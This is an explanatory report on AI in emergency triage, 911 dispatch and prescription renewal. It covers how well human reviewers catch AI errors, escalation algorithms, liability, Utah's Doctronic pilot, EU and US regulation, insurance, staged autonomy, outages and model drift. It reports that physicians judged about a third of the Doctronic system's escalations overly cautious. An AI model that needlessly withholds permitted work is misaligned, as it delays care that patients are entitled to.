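Chanda and colleagues present their results as a success for AI assistance, since physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The same counts can show what the physicians added to the AI:

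| Who decides | Wrong answers out of 736 |
|---|---|
| Physician alone | 215 (29%) |
| Physician after seeing the AI's answer | 128 (17%) |
| AI alone | 92 (12.5%) |
| Perfect choice between the two | 44 (6%) |

The physicians corrected 31 of the 92 cases that the AI got wrong, but they also gave a wrong final answer in 67 cases that the AI got right. The AI's answers alone would have been more accurate. The AI ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open model that is weak by current standards. With a stronger model, the physicians would have had fewer errors to catch.

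One reply is that people have information the system lacks. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) gives the example of an algorithm that recommends fluids for a patient with sepsis without data on the patient's kidney failure, which could make the fluids fatal. A nurse at the bedside may know about the kidney failure. In the studies above, the physician mostly lacks this advantage, because the physician and the AI work from the same written case or simulated conversation. The studies are therefore weak evidence against using a reviewer who can see the patient, but much stronger evidence against using one in another building who reads the same record as the software.

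People also make different errors from the system, so a reviewer could correct some of the system's. In the table, always choosing the better of the physician's and the AI's answers would have cut the AI's errors from 92 to 44. But the physicians could not reliably tell which answer was right, so they missed most of this improvement. An organisation that justifies human review this way has to show that its reviewers can tell which answer is right, or give them something that helps, such as Qazi and colleagues' warning colours.

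The last reply is that someone must handle cases nobody foresaw, like the Bourbon Street attack, which briefly looked like a hit-and-run. This is a good reason to keep skilled people on duty who can take over, but it doesn't justify having them approve every routine decision, which could keep them too busy to notice an unusual case.

### Errors caught, errors introduced and delay

Suppose an AI in Ruth's emergency department rates the urgency of 10,000 patients and under-triages 200 of them. A nurse has to approve each rating. The nurse catches 30% of the errors, or 60, but also lowers 25 correct ratings. Approval adds three minutes to each patient's wait. Suppose that for 500 time-critical patients, the delay does an average of 2% as much harm as under-triage would. The total harm from the delay is then equal to under-triaging 10 patients.

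The nurse's net value is 60 − 25 − 10 = 25 patients spared the harm of under-triage. All these figures and the variations below are invented.

| | Errors caught | Errors introduced | Harm from delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse approves every rating | 60 | 25 | 10 | +25 |
| The same, but approval takes 15 minutes | 60 | 25 | 50 | −15 |
| The same, but the AI makes half as many errors | 30 | 25 | 10 | −5 |
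| Nurse reviews only the 1,000 least certain ratings | 45 | 3 | 1 | +41 |

When the department is crowded and approval takes 15 minutes, requiring the same nurse's approval does more harm than good. This also happens if the AI improves enough, because the nurse has fewer errors to catch but still makes mistakes and adds a delay. With the original three-minute wait, approval helps overall only if the AI under-triages more than about 117 patients in 10,000.

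In the last row, the nurse does better by reviewing a tenth of the cases. This assumes that 150 of the AI's 200 errors are among the 1,000 ratings it is least certain about. If its certainty is unrelated to its accuracy, those 1,000 ratings would include only about 20 errors. The nurse would catch 6 of them, and the net value would fall to 2.

### When the system decides to ask

Some systems, like San Diego's call-taking software, pass only the cases they can't handle to a person, which is called selective escalation. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, provide a precise way to judge how well a system does it. Let g = 1 if help would materially improve the system's answer, and let a = 0 if the system acts alone. The missed-support error is:

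P(a = 0 | g = 1)

The error is the share of cases in which the system acted alone, out of all the cases in which help would have made a difference. A system that always asks for help has an error of zero but saves nobody any work. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for a given error, a system asks least often if it asks only when the probability that help would improve the answer is above a cutoff. This differs from asking whenever the system is unsure. If a dispatcher would be just as unsure as the system about a faint, muffled call, passing it on only adds delay.

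The central weakness of selective escalation is that a system that is confident but wrong does not escalate the case. Kiyani and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that confidently judges a patient with Alzheimer's disease to be healthy and never consults the available clinician. In their experiments, all the models were poor at deciding when to request help. Using the models' stated confidence to make this decision was also unreliable, leading to fewer requests on some tasks and many more on others, with the same missed-support error.

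Their remedy is to ask for help at random in a small share of the cases the system would otherwise handle alone. These checks are necessary because nobody can learn whether help would have made a difference without getting it. If a check shows that help was needed, the algorithm lowers the cutoff so the system asks more often. The algorithm can also learn which kinds of case tend to need help. With this learning, the system asked for help less often than the model would have if it had decided for itself, at the same missed-support error, in all 12 combinations of task and model.

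There are good reasons to be careful about using this method in emergencies:

- The models were small or old (Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini), and no live clinicians took part. In the diagnosis task, "help" meant more information about the patient from a dataset. A real dispatcher may be slow or wrong.
- Random checks measure confident errors but prevent few of them. If a centre checks 2% of the calls that its AI handles alone, the other 98% of confidently missed emergencies still go through. With 1,000 such calls a day and one missed emergency among them, the centre would find one about every 50 days.
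- The mathematical guarantee is loose when emergencies are rare. With random checks at a rate of 5%, and 10,000 cases in which help would have mattered, the proven limit still lets the missed-support error exceed its target by more than 25 percentage points. In the experiments the error did settle at the target, but a safety case could not rely on the proof alone.

A centre can add protections that don't depend on the system's confidence. One is to set fixed rules, like the trigger words in Craighead County that send a caller to a dispatcher regardless of how the agent assesses the rest of the call. Another is to have a different model rate each case and to escalate if the two disagree, though this won't catch errors that both models make. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies did better than models that reviewed their own work, but the benefit depended on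 having a strong model as the final reviewer.

### Measuring a reviewer's value

A hospital or call centre can copy the method used in the trials with planted errors. It would build simulated cases from real ones with known outcomes, then insert the kinds of mistakes its own system made during a silent run. Reviewers would handle these cases with the same screen and time limit as in real work. The cases are simulated because planting errors in live ones would endanger patients.

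The test should also include correct decisions that look surprising, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The organisation can then count the errors caught, the correct decisions overturned and the minutes used, as in the example of the nurse. The organisation needs to compare these results with how the system does alone on the same cases to see whether review is worth having.

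A reviewer can make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its suggestion, so a shared mistake isn't always automation bias. To measure how often this happens, Cusacovich and colleagues ran the AI in the background of some consultations, hidden from the physician. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 38.8% of consultations where it was hidden and 55.8% where it was visible. Seeing the suggestion may have caused the difference of 17 percentage points, but with only 13 physicians and 260 consultations, it could be due to chance (P = .09).

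A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch 24 of 40 planted errors (60%), their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. The test is also likely to overstate that rate if half the cases contain errors, as in the Pakistani trial, because reviewers soon learn to be suspicious. A more realistic test would hide a few errors among hundreds of routine cases and run for a whole shift.

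An evaluation needs to report results separately for reviewers with different levels of experience. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites one study of medical images in which junior readers gained the most from AI, and another in which inexperienced readers were most easily misled by its mistakes. An average over all staff could hide that review works on the day shift, with a senior nurse, but fails at two in the morning, when Ruth arrives.

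## Deciding who answers for the outcome

Suppose the software in Ruth's emergency department decides that her chest pressure can wait, a tired nurse approves the rating, and Ruth has a heart attack in the waiting room. Her family will want to know who is responsible. That question covers four separate duties:

- Explaining: telling the family what the hospital decided, on what information, and what part the software played.
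- Correcting: reversing the rating while that can still help Ruth, and changing the system so that it does not repeat the mistake.
- Compensating: paying for the harm.
- Facing discipline: losing a licence, a job or permission to operate because of misconduct.

The same person need not owe all four. A hospital may pay a family even when nobody committed misconduct, and a licensing board may suspend a nurse without the family receiving anything. Organisations often promise that a clinician "remains responsible" for what an AI system does. That promise identifies whom a board could discipline, but not who would pay or who could explain the decision.

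### Who carries each duty

The table shows the usual position, though details vary between countries and American states.

| Duty | Advisory system | Autonomous system |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | The clinician or dispatcher, who can give reasons | The hospital or call centre, using records that the developer may hold |
| Correcting | The clinician for this patient, the employer for the procedure | The hospital or call centre, if it has someone who can step in; the developer for the model; a public authority, by suspending the system |
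| Compensating | The clinician's insurer or employer | The hospital or call centre if it was careless, the developer if the product was defective, otherwise perhaps nobody |
| Facing discipline | The clinician, before a licensing board | The company, if a public authority has power over it |

American malpractice law fits the middle column. A patient has to show that the clinician's care fell below what a reasonable colleague would have provided, and that this caused the harm. Hospitals are normally liable for their employees' negligence too. The developer is harder to hold liable, because the software's advice reaches the patient only through a clinician who could have rejected it. In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards similarly advised that physicians who use AI remain accountable for the care they give.

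If nobody saw Ruth's rating before it took effect, no clinician was negligent in accepting it. Her family would have to show that the hospital chose or monitored the system carelessly, or that the developer sold a defective product. Suppose the hospital tested the system properly, and it misses 2% of heart attacks while triage nurses miss 4%. Both claims might then fail, even though Ruth's injury is as serious as if a careless nurse had caused it.

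One solution is to compensate injured patients without deciding who was at fault, as New Zealand's public accident scheme does for injuries caused by treatment. Another is to make the developer pay. The AMA has argued since 2019 that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for its failures, and should accept it and carry insurance. Digital Diagnostics, whose software detects diabetic eye disease without a physician's interpretation, has accepted liability for its performance. Accepting liability is easier for a company whose product performs one narrow task than for one whose product rates every arriving patient.

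Many American states restrict negligence claims against public 911 services. Washington's Supreme Court narrowed one such restriction in *Norg v. City of Seattle* (2023). Delaura Norg had called 911 because her husband was having a heart attack, and the crews first went to the wrong building. The court held that the couple could sue the city for responding carelessly. If software made the decision in a state with stronger immunity, a caller might be able to sue only the developer.

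### The moral crumple zone

Even when software makes most of a decision, blame tends to fall on the person closest to it. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator with little control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and its makers.

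One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. The automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, and then returned control to them at the most difficult moment. Much of the public discussion was still about pilot error.

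The person supervising an automated system can be punished for its failure even when the company that deployed it is not. In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had failed to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez had been looking at a phone and was partly to blame, but Uber had given one person the dull job of watching a system that seldom needed help.

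A nurse who approves triage ratings has a similar job. In the earlier invented example, the nurse caught 60 of the software's 200 errors and missed the other 140. Punishing the nurse for one of those 140 would be arbitrary unless the nurse had handled that case worse than the rest. An equally skilled replacement would miss about as many. A fairer standard is how other reviewers do on tests with planted errors. If most of them miss the same error under normal working conditions, the hospital has set up the review badly, but if nearly all catch it, it is reasonable to ask why this nurse missed it.

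### What Utah waived

Utah has published unusually detailed terms for letting AI make a clinical decision. Its pilot with the company Doctronic covers routine prescription renewals, which are easier to handle than emergency decisions because most patients can wait a day for a physician if the system's output is uncertain.

A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in health. The system checks the prescription against a national database, then either renews it for 30, 60 or 90 days or sends the request to a physician. It is not allowed to prescribe a new drug or change a treatment plan.

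The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, and it can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The terms treat the four duties very differently.

The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice when the system renews a prescription within the agreed terms. It also agreed not to pursue clinicians for unprofessional conduct if their only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber and they have no direct contact with the patient. This spares those clinicians one form of the moral crumple zone, in which they would risk their licences over decisions they had not made. But it also means the division has agreed to discipline neither the company nor the named prescriber for a renewal within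 the terms.

At least on paper, the agreement preserves every legal remedy, including compensation, for patients whom the system harms. It also requires Doctronic to cover claims against the two state offices that arise from its work in the pilot.

Several people can correct a decision. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, pharmacists can refer a doubtful renewal to a physician, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

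The agreement makes it easier for the regulator than for the patient to find out how a decision was made. Doctronic must tell users that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state, and it must identify each AI renewal to the pharmacist. It also logs every decision point for review. But the agreement exempts the system from having to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, as other telehealth providers must. An injured patient might therefore have to sue to get information that the state can request.

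### The drugs, the reviews and the first results

The system can renew about 190 common drugs. The list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It still includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, even though physicians commonly use blood tests to check that patients on either drug are taking a suitable dose.

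Physician review declines in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, the system sends renewals itself and a physician reviews every one afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases. That would be a much weaker safeguard than the agreement requires. In July 2026, physicians were still reviewing every renewal.

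Physicians would find rare errors slowly in the third phase. If one renewal in 1,000 were unsafe and physicians reviewed 10% of all renewals, they would find, on average, one unsafe renewal for every 10,000 renewals. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but does not set the score Doctronic needs to move to the next phase.

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. News reports gave different agreement rates, 91% and 97%. Both come from the state's data sheet, but they measure different things. For every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and escalated 28. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the first physician agreed with about 66 of the 72 (91%) and wanted more information on the rest. A second physician then reviewed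 the disputed cases. At least one of the two physicians agreed with the AI on about 70 of the 72 (97%), according to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026). Physicians judged about 9 of the 28 escalations overly cautious.

The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor, because the second physician apparently reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. Another physician might have objected to some of the 66 that the first approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed a problem that the AI never asked about. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

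A better sign is that the disagreements seem to have been minor. At about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated every disagreement as minor-to-moderate risk or lower. But even if there were no serious errors among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most measurements of benefit for later phases.

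### The medical board's objections

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without that judgment may stay on outdated treatment for years. The American College of Physicians also objected to any system that approves renewals without a physician reviewing them and being accountable for them at the time of approval.

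The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. They also complained that board members had written the letter outside a public meeting. The board later ratified the letter unanimously at a meeting.

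The state has the better argument on the first phase, because a physician's approval before every renewal is close to ordinary care. The board's objection is stronger for the later phases. Its complaint about consultation is also fair, since the state had suspended patient-protection rules without asking the board, which advises it on them. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told the Associated Press that officials had in effect said to members that they "don't have a say in it", according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

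### The $200 cap

Doctronic had asked the state to let its AI do work that normally requires a physician. Yet its terms of service said the company could not be held liable for medical malpractice, denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who bled badly after an unsafe renewal of a blood thinner could have had a legal remedy under the state's agreement that the terms of service capped. A court might have refused to enforce the cap, but the patient would have had to contest it first.

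Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, drew attention to these disclaimers in March 2026, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The state's AI office agreed in its memorandum of 6 May that there was a problem, reasoning that Doctronic was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes a physician to malpractice claims. For AI renewals, the office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer without replacing it, deleting the denial of a doctor–patient relationship, and lifting the damages cap.

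The same memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, from the list. Patients taking any of three drugs that prevent clots would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and a worrying answer would send the request to a physician. The office decided against requiring access to a patient's full health record, although it acknowledged that such records are most useful in treating chronic disease, as the pilot does. It argued that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose access under such a requirement, and that pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew prescriptions without full records.

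*Healthcare AI*, a later State of Utah slide deck for the board, lists one drug as removed and the terms as updated "to clarify liability". The slides do not give the new wording, so a patient should read the current terms before relying on the change.

Utah set stricter terms for a later company. In October 2026 it let Nolla Health's AI write first-time prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. To move to a phase with less review, Nolla must reach 95% agreement with physicians and catch every case in which a patient should not have the drug, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The law firm notes that the state's waivers don't protect the companies or their clinicians from lawsuits. Each prescription still carries a clinician's name even though the AI writes it, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions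 Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). An injured patient would probably sue that clinician first.

Other states are taking disciplinary action over AI instead of suspending it. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint over an AI chatbot. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes the complaint as the first action of its kind by a state medical board.

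### European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists several emergency uses of AI as high-risk: evaluating and classifying emergency calls, dispatching or prioritizing ambulances, police or firefighters, and triaging emergency patients. Software that only advises a dispatcher can also fall into this category, because it is not limited to autonomous systems.

The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as many medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Public authorities may have until August 2030 to make older systems comply if the design has not changed significantly.

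The human oversight duty requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. The hospital or call centre must assign people with the training and authority to do this. The Act does not require a person to approve each decision, so an autonomous triage system can be lawful. The Pakistani trial of physicians trained to use AI suggests that awareness of automation bias is weak protection by itself.

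If an organisation uses a listed high-risk system to make or support decisions about people, the Act also requires it to tell them. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask what role the AI played and what the main reasons for the decision were.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A decision about whether Ruth gets an ambulance would surely count. The article allows exceptions, but a decision that uses health data generally needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A frightened caller can hardly give considered consent, so a European call centre would probably need a specific law before letting software refuse an ambulance.

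Adding a person who always agrees with the software may not avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a triage score could itself be an automated decision if dispatchers almost always follow it. The GDPR's main remedies, asking for human intervention and contesting the result, come too late for someone whose heart has stopped, so in an emergency a person has to be available before the harm occurs.

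For compensation, a new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person does not have to prove that the developer was careless. They must still prove a defect, an injury and a link between the two, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses.
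- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that seems likely.
- A developer cannot exclude or limit its liability to the injured person by contract, so terms like Doctronic's $200 cap would have no effect.

The directive does not make clear whether a developer is liable for the system that misses 2% of heart attacks when nurses miss 4%. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a developer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfection. National law still governs claims against a hospital for careless use. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

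### American rules on time-critical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless it qualifies for an exemption Congress created in 2016. Exempt software must support a health professional's decision and not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must also let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

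In guidance issued in January 2026, the FDA interpreted the exemption more generously. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave a single specific recommendation counted as a device. The agency now does not intend to enforce device rules on such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The FDA did not extend this leniency to time-critical decisions. A clinician who must act at once is unlikely to have time to examine the reasons for a recommendation, so software for such decisions still counts as a medical device even if a clinician makes the final decision. A program that warns a triage nurse that Ruth is probably having a heart attack would therefore normally need FDA review, while one that suggests a cholesterol drug at a routine appointment might not. In effect, the FDA treats software that gives advice in an emergency as much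 closer to software that acts on its own.

An autonomous system cannot use the exemption, because it does not support a professional's decision. A tool that advises patients directly cannot use it either, and it is doubtful whether one for dispatchers without clinical licences could. Doctronic regards its system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Utah cannot waive federal law, so the state's agreement does not settle whether the system needs that permission.

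FDA review checks a product before sale but does not compensate people the product harms. It can make compensation harder to get, because manufacturers are largely protected from state-law claims over devices that pass the agency's strictest review. Most medical AI goes through lighter forms of review, which give manufacturers much less protection.

### Whether insurance pays

The right to sue is worth little if the defendant cannot pay, so an organisation needs to know who insures the system's decisions. Insurers wrote most malpractice policies to cover negligence by human clinicians, and many policies do not mention AI. A physician who accepts bad advice from software is probably covered, because the physician still made the decision. If the software acts alone, the insurer can argue that no insured clinician provided the service.

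General liability insurers have begun to exclude some AI risks explicitly. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader clause that excludes any use of AI from several kinds of professional and management policies. These exclusions apply only to policies that contain them, so a hospital has to check whether its own policies do.

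Some insurers now sell cover for AI failures, and Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI. But according to Mello in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, courts have not yet decided whether a company like Doctronic carries the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor. Until they do, knowing that a company has a policy offers little reassurance unless the policy's limits and exclusions are public.

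Before handing decisions to an AI system, a hospital or call centre should ask its own insurer and the developer's to state in writing whether each policy covers a decision that no person approved, and whether one error repeated across 500 patients counts as one claim or 500. The second question matters more for software than for a clinician, because a faulty update can harm many people before anyone notices.

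### Callers who do not know

None of this helps people who never learn that software was involved. Seattle did not tell 911 callers that Corti's software was analysing their calls and prompting dispatchers to transfer some to the nurse line.

The live prompts began after Pamela Hogan's transfer, so they could not have contributed to her death. But suppose Ruth had called in 2025, reached the nurse line and died waiting. Her family's lawyer would ask for the recording and the dispatcher's notes, but without knowing about the software, would have no reason to ask whether a prompt had appeared, what threshold had triggered it, or whether Corti still had the data. The deadline for suing might pass before anyone asked.

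The dispatcher would suffer too. The transfer would sound like one person's bad judgment, because the recording wouldn't include the prompt that encouraged it. The dispatcher would then be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's part in the decision, even if nobody intended this. It would also hide any pattern, since ten families with the same complaint would each blame a different dispatcher.

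A reasonable objection to telling callers during the call is that even a five-second notice delays help for someone who is not breathing. A city can instead explain its use of AI publicly and notify callers afterwards, for instance by text message. Each call record should also include the software's recommendation, the version and threshold in use, and whether the dispatcher followed the recommendation.

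## Running the system and being able to stop it

Recording the software's recommendations protects callers only if someone checks the records while the system is running and can stop it. Before an autonomous system takes its first live case, the organisation therefore needs a named person with authority to switch it off, enough staff to take over its work, and figures showing how many emergencies staff missed without the system.

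### Widening autonomy in stages

An organisation can limit the harm from an unexpected fault by giving the system little freedom at first and more as evidence accumulates. Utah based the increases on the number of patients, and San Diego based them on the length of time on live calls. Several frameworks published in 2026 set out general rules for this approach.

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) sets autonomy separately for each skill, so an agent might answer questions about road closures on its own but need approval to close a noise complaint. More autonomy requires evidence of competence at that skill and a person's recorded authorisation. If quality falls, the system automatically reduces its autonomy. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, recommends at least three work cycles without a critical error before the first increase in autonomy, five before the second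 and eight before the third. A single critical error or a shortage of people to check the output immediately reverses an increase, and any team member can order the reversal.

Counting cycles works poorly where emergencies are rare. Suppose a telephone line receives 20 real emergencies in each two-week cycle. Eight cycles without a miss would cover 160 emergencies, and the true miss rate could still plausibly be almost 2% (3/160). A call centre should count emergencies instead. The table gives invented conditions for the non-emergency line in Ruth's county.

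| Stage | What the AI may do | Condition for advancing | Condition for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Record what it would have done | In 300 real emergencies, it misses no more than call-takers do | None, because it affects nobody |
| Approval | Propose closing a call, which a call-taker accepts or refuses | In 300 more emergencies, it never proposes closing a call that describes obvious danger | One such proposal |
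| Limited autonomy | Close calls on three simple topics, in the daytime | Follow-up of 10,000 closed calls finds fewer than 16 missed emergencies | 16 misses, or one closed call that described obvious danger |
| Wider autonomy | Close any routine call, at any hour | None | The same, or too few staff to take over |

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) adds that each step needs named clinical and technical owners, a procedure for undoing it and a written list of unresolved risks. *ClinGuard* (2026) includes a "circuit breaker", which lowers the system's autonomy and sends the remaining work to people if near misses, delays or unfair differences between groups increase. The breaker also reacts to unusual patterns of agreement, which could mean reviewers have stopped reading. But it may trip during a surge, when those people are already busy.

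### Outages and spare staff

A storm can bring a surge of calls and also cut the power to the computers that answer them. Heavy demand can also overload a system that still has power. In the Copenhagen trial, a quarter of the calls went unprocessed because the servers were too small. When the system fails, staff have to take over at the busiest moment and do work they may no longer practise.

Operators in Norfolk, Virginia, handled about a third fewer non-emergency calls after AI began answering the non-emergency line in September 2026, according to WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026). If the AI fails, that workload would rise by about half. In Craighead County, where AI cut the non-emergency workload by 56%, it would more than double. The maker of AVA, Lake County's AI call-taker, told CBS News that AVA had handled as many as 300 calls at once in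 training, and no county could supply 300 people to replace it.

Norfolk's 911 manager says the AI will not replace staff. Keeping staff protects callers as well as jobs, because staff can take over from the AI. But the police chief told the city council in August that the division was short 16 people out of 83. If a centre stops filling vacancies because the AI is handling the workload, it can end up with too few people to take over, even if nobody decided to reduce staffing.

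A partial failure can continue for hours before anyone understands it. In September 2025 the Australian telephone company Optus upgraded a firewall, a job assessed as low risk, according to TelSoc's *News and Events*. Ordinary calls went through by another route, but emergency calls did not. Over almost 14 hours, 605 people tried to reach the emergency number and about 75% of their calls failed (Manekar and Lahiri, 2025, *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade*). Staff had paid too little attention to the alerts. Optus at first reported "up to 10 calls" to the government, according to Chisholm, a senior official, in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*. Chisholm linked the failure to three deaths, while Manekar and Lahiri reported two.

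No AI was involved, but an AI call-taker could fail in the same way, with the line ringing normally while emergency calls reach no one. The clearest sign is a failed test call. A centre can place an automatic call every few minutes that describes an emergency, and sound an alarm in the dispatch room if the call does not reach the right queue. The centre should then send every caller straight to a person. The telephone system should do this automatically if the AI does not answer within seconds.

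The fallback needs testing too. When Oakland's police dispatch system failed in October 2026, both of its fallback systems also failed, according to KTVU's *Oakland 911 disruption*. Dispatchers noticed the fault at 8:30 p.m., but the department did not start transferring 911 calls to neighbouring centres until 9:45. Working from those centres, Oakland's dispatchers could respond only to the most urgent calls. Police found cut copper and fibre-optic cables, and the outage lasted more than 24 hours, according to CBS News' *Oakland 911 system restored, investigation underway after police find cut cables*. In Los Angeles County, a 13-hour failure in February 2026 began in a call-handling platform that the sheriff's department neither owned nor maintained (Los Angeles Times' *911 system goes down across L.A. County Sheriff's Department areas overnight* (2026)). Calls there went automatically to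 patrol stations' business lines.

The regular shifts without the AI that keep staff in practice can also serve as drills. A centre can hold one every month, starting with quiet shifts and moving on to busy ones, and measure how long callers wait. It also needs a plan for outages that last too long for one shift to cover by working harder. When a cyberattack forces hospitals back to manual procedures, they use them for more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*.

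### Drift and the Epic sepsis model

Drift is a change in a model's performance after launch, usually because patients, callers or working practices have changed. The best-known cautionary case is a model that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Epic, which supplies hospital record systems, released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals used it to alert staff.

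Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Researchers measured only 0.63 across nearly 40,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised alerts for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It also missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

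Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when clinicians intervened, so the model partly learned to predict what clinicians already knew. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results elsewhere ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients (University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

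These results show poor performance across hospitals, which local testing before launch could have revealed. The sudden change came with COVID-19. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct.

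Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92. The new version beat the old one at every site, but only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. To catch 60% of cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected. In August 2025, 95 organisations used the second version for live alerts, and more than 100 still used the first.

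A model's positive predictive value can fall because the outcome it predicts has become rarer, even if the model has not got worse. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict death or hospital admission within 90 days. Its positive predictive value fell from 18.3% for 2016 scores to 14.3% for 2020 scores. But the share of veterans who died or were admitted also fell, from 3.8% to 3.0%, which by itself would explain most of the drop. The model's sensitivity stayed at about 48%. Nothing changed significantly between 2016 and 2018, so several yearly audits could have found no problem before the pandemic caused one within months.

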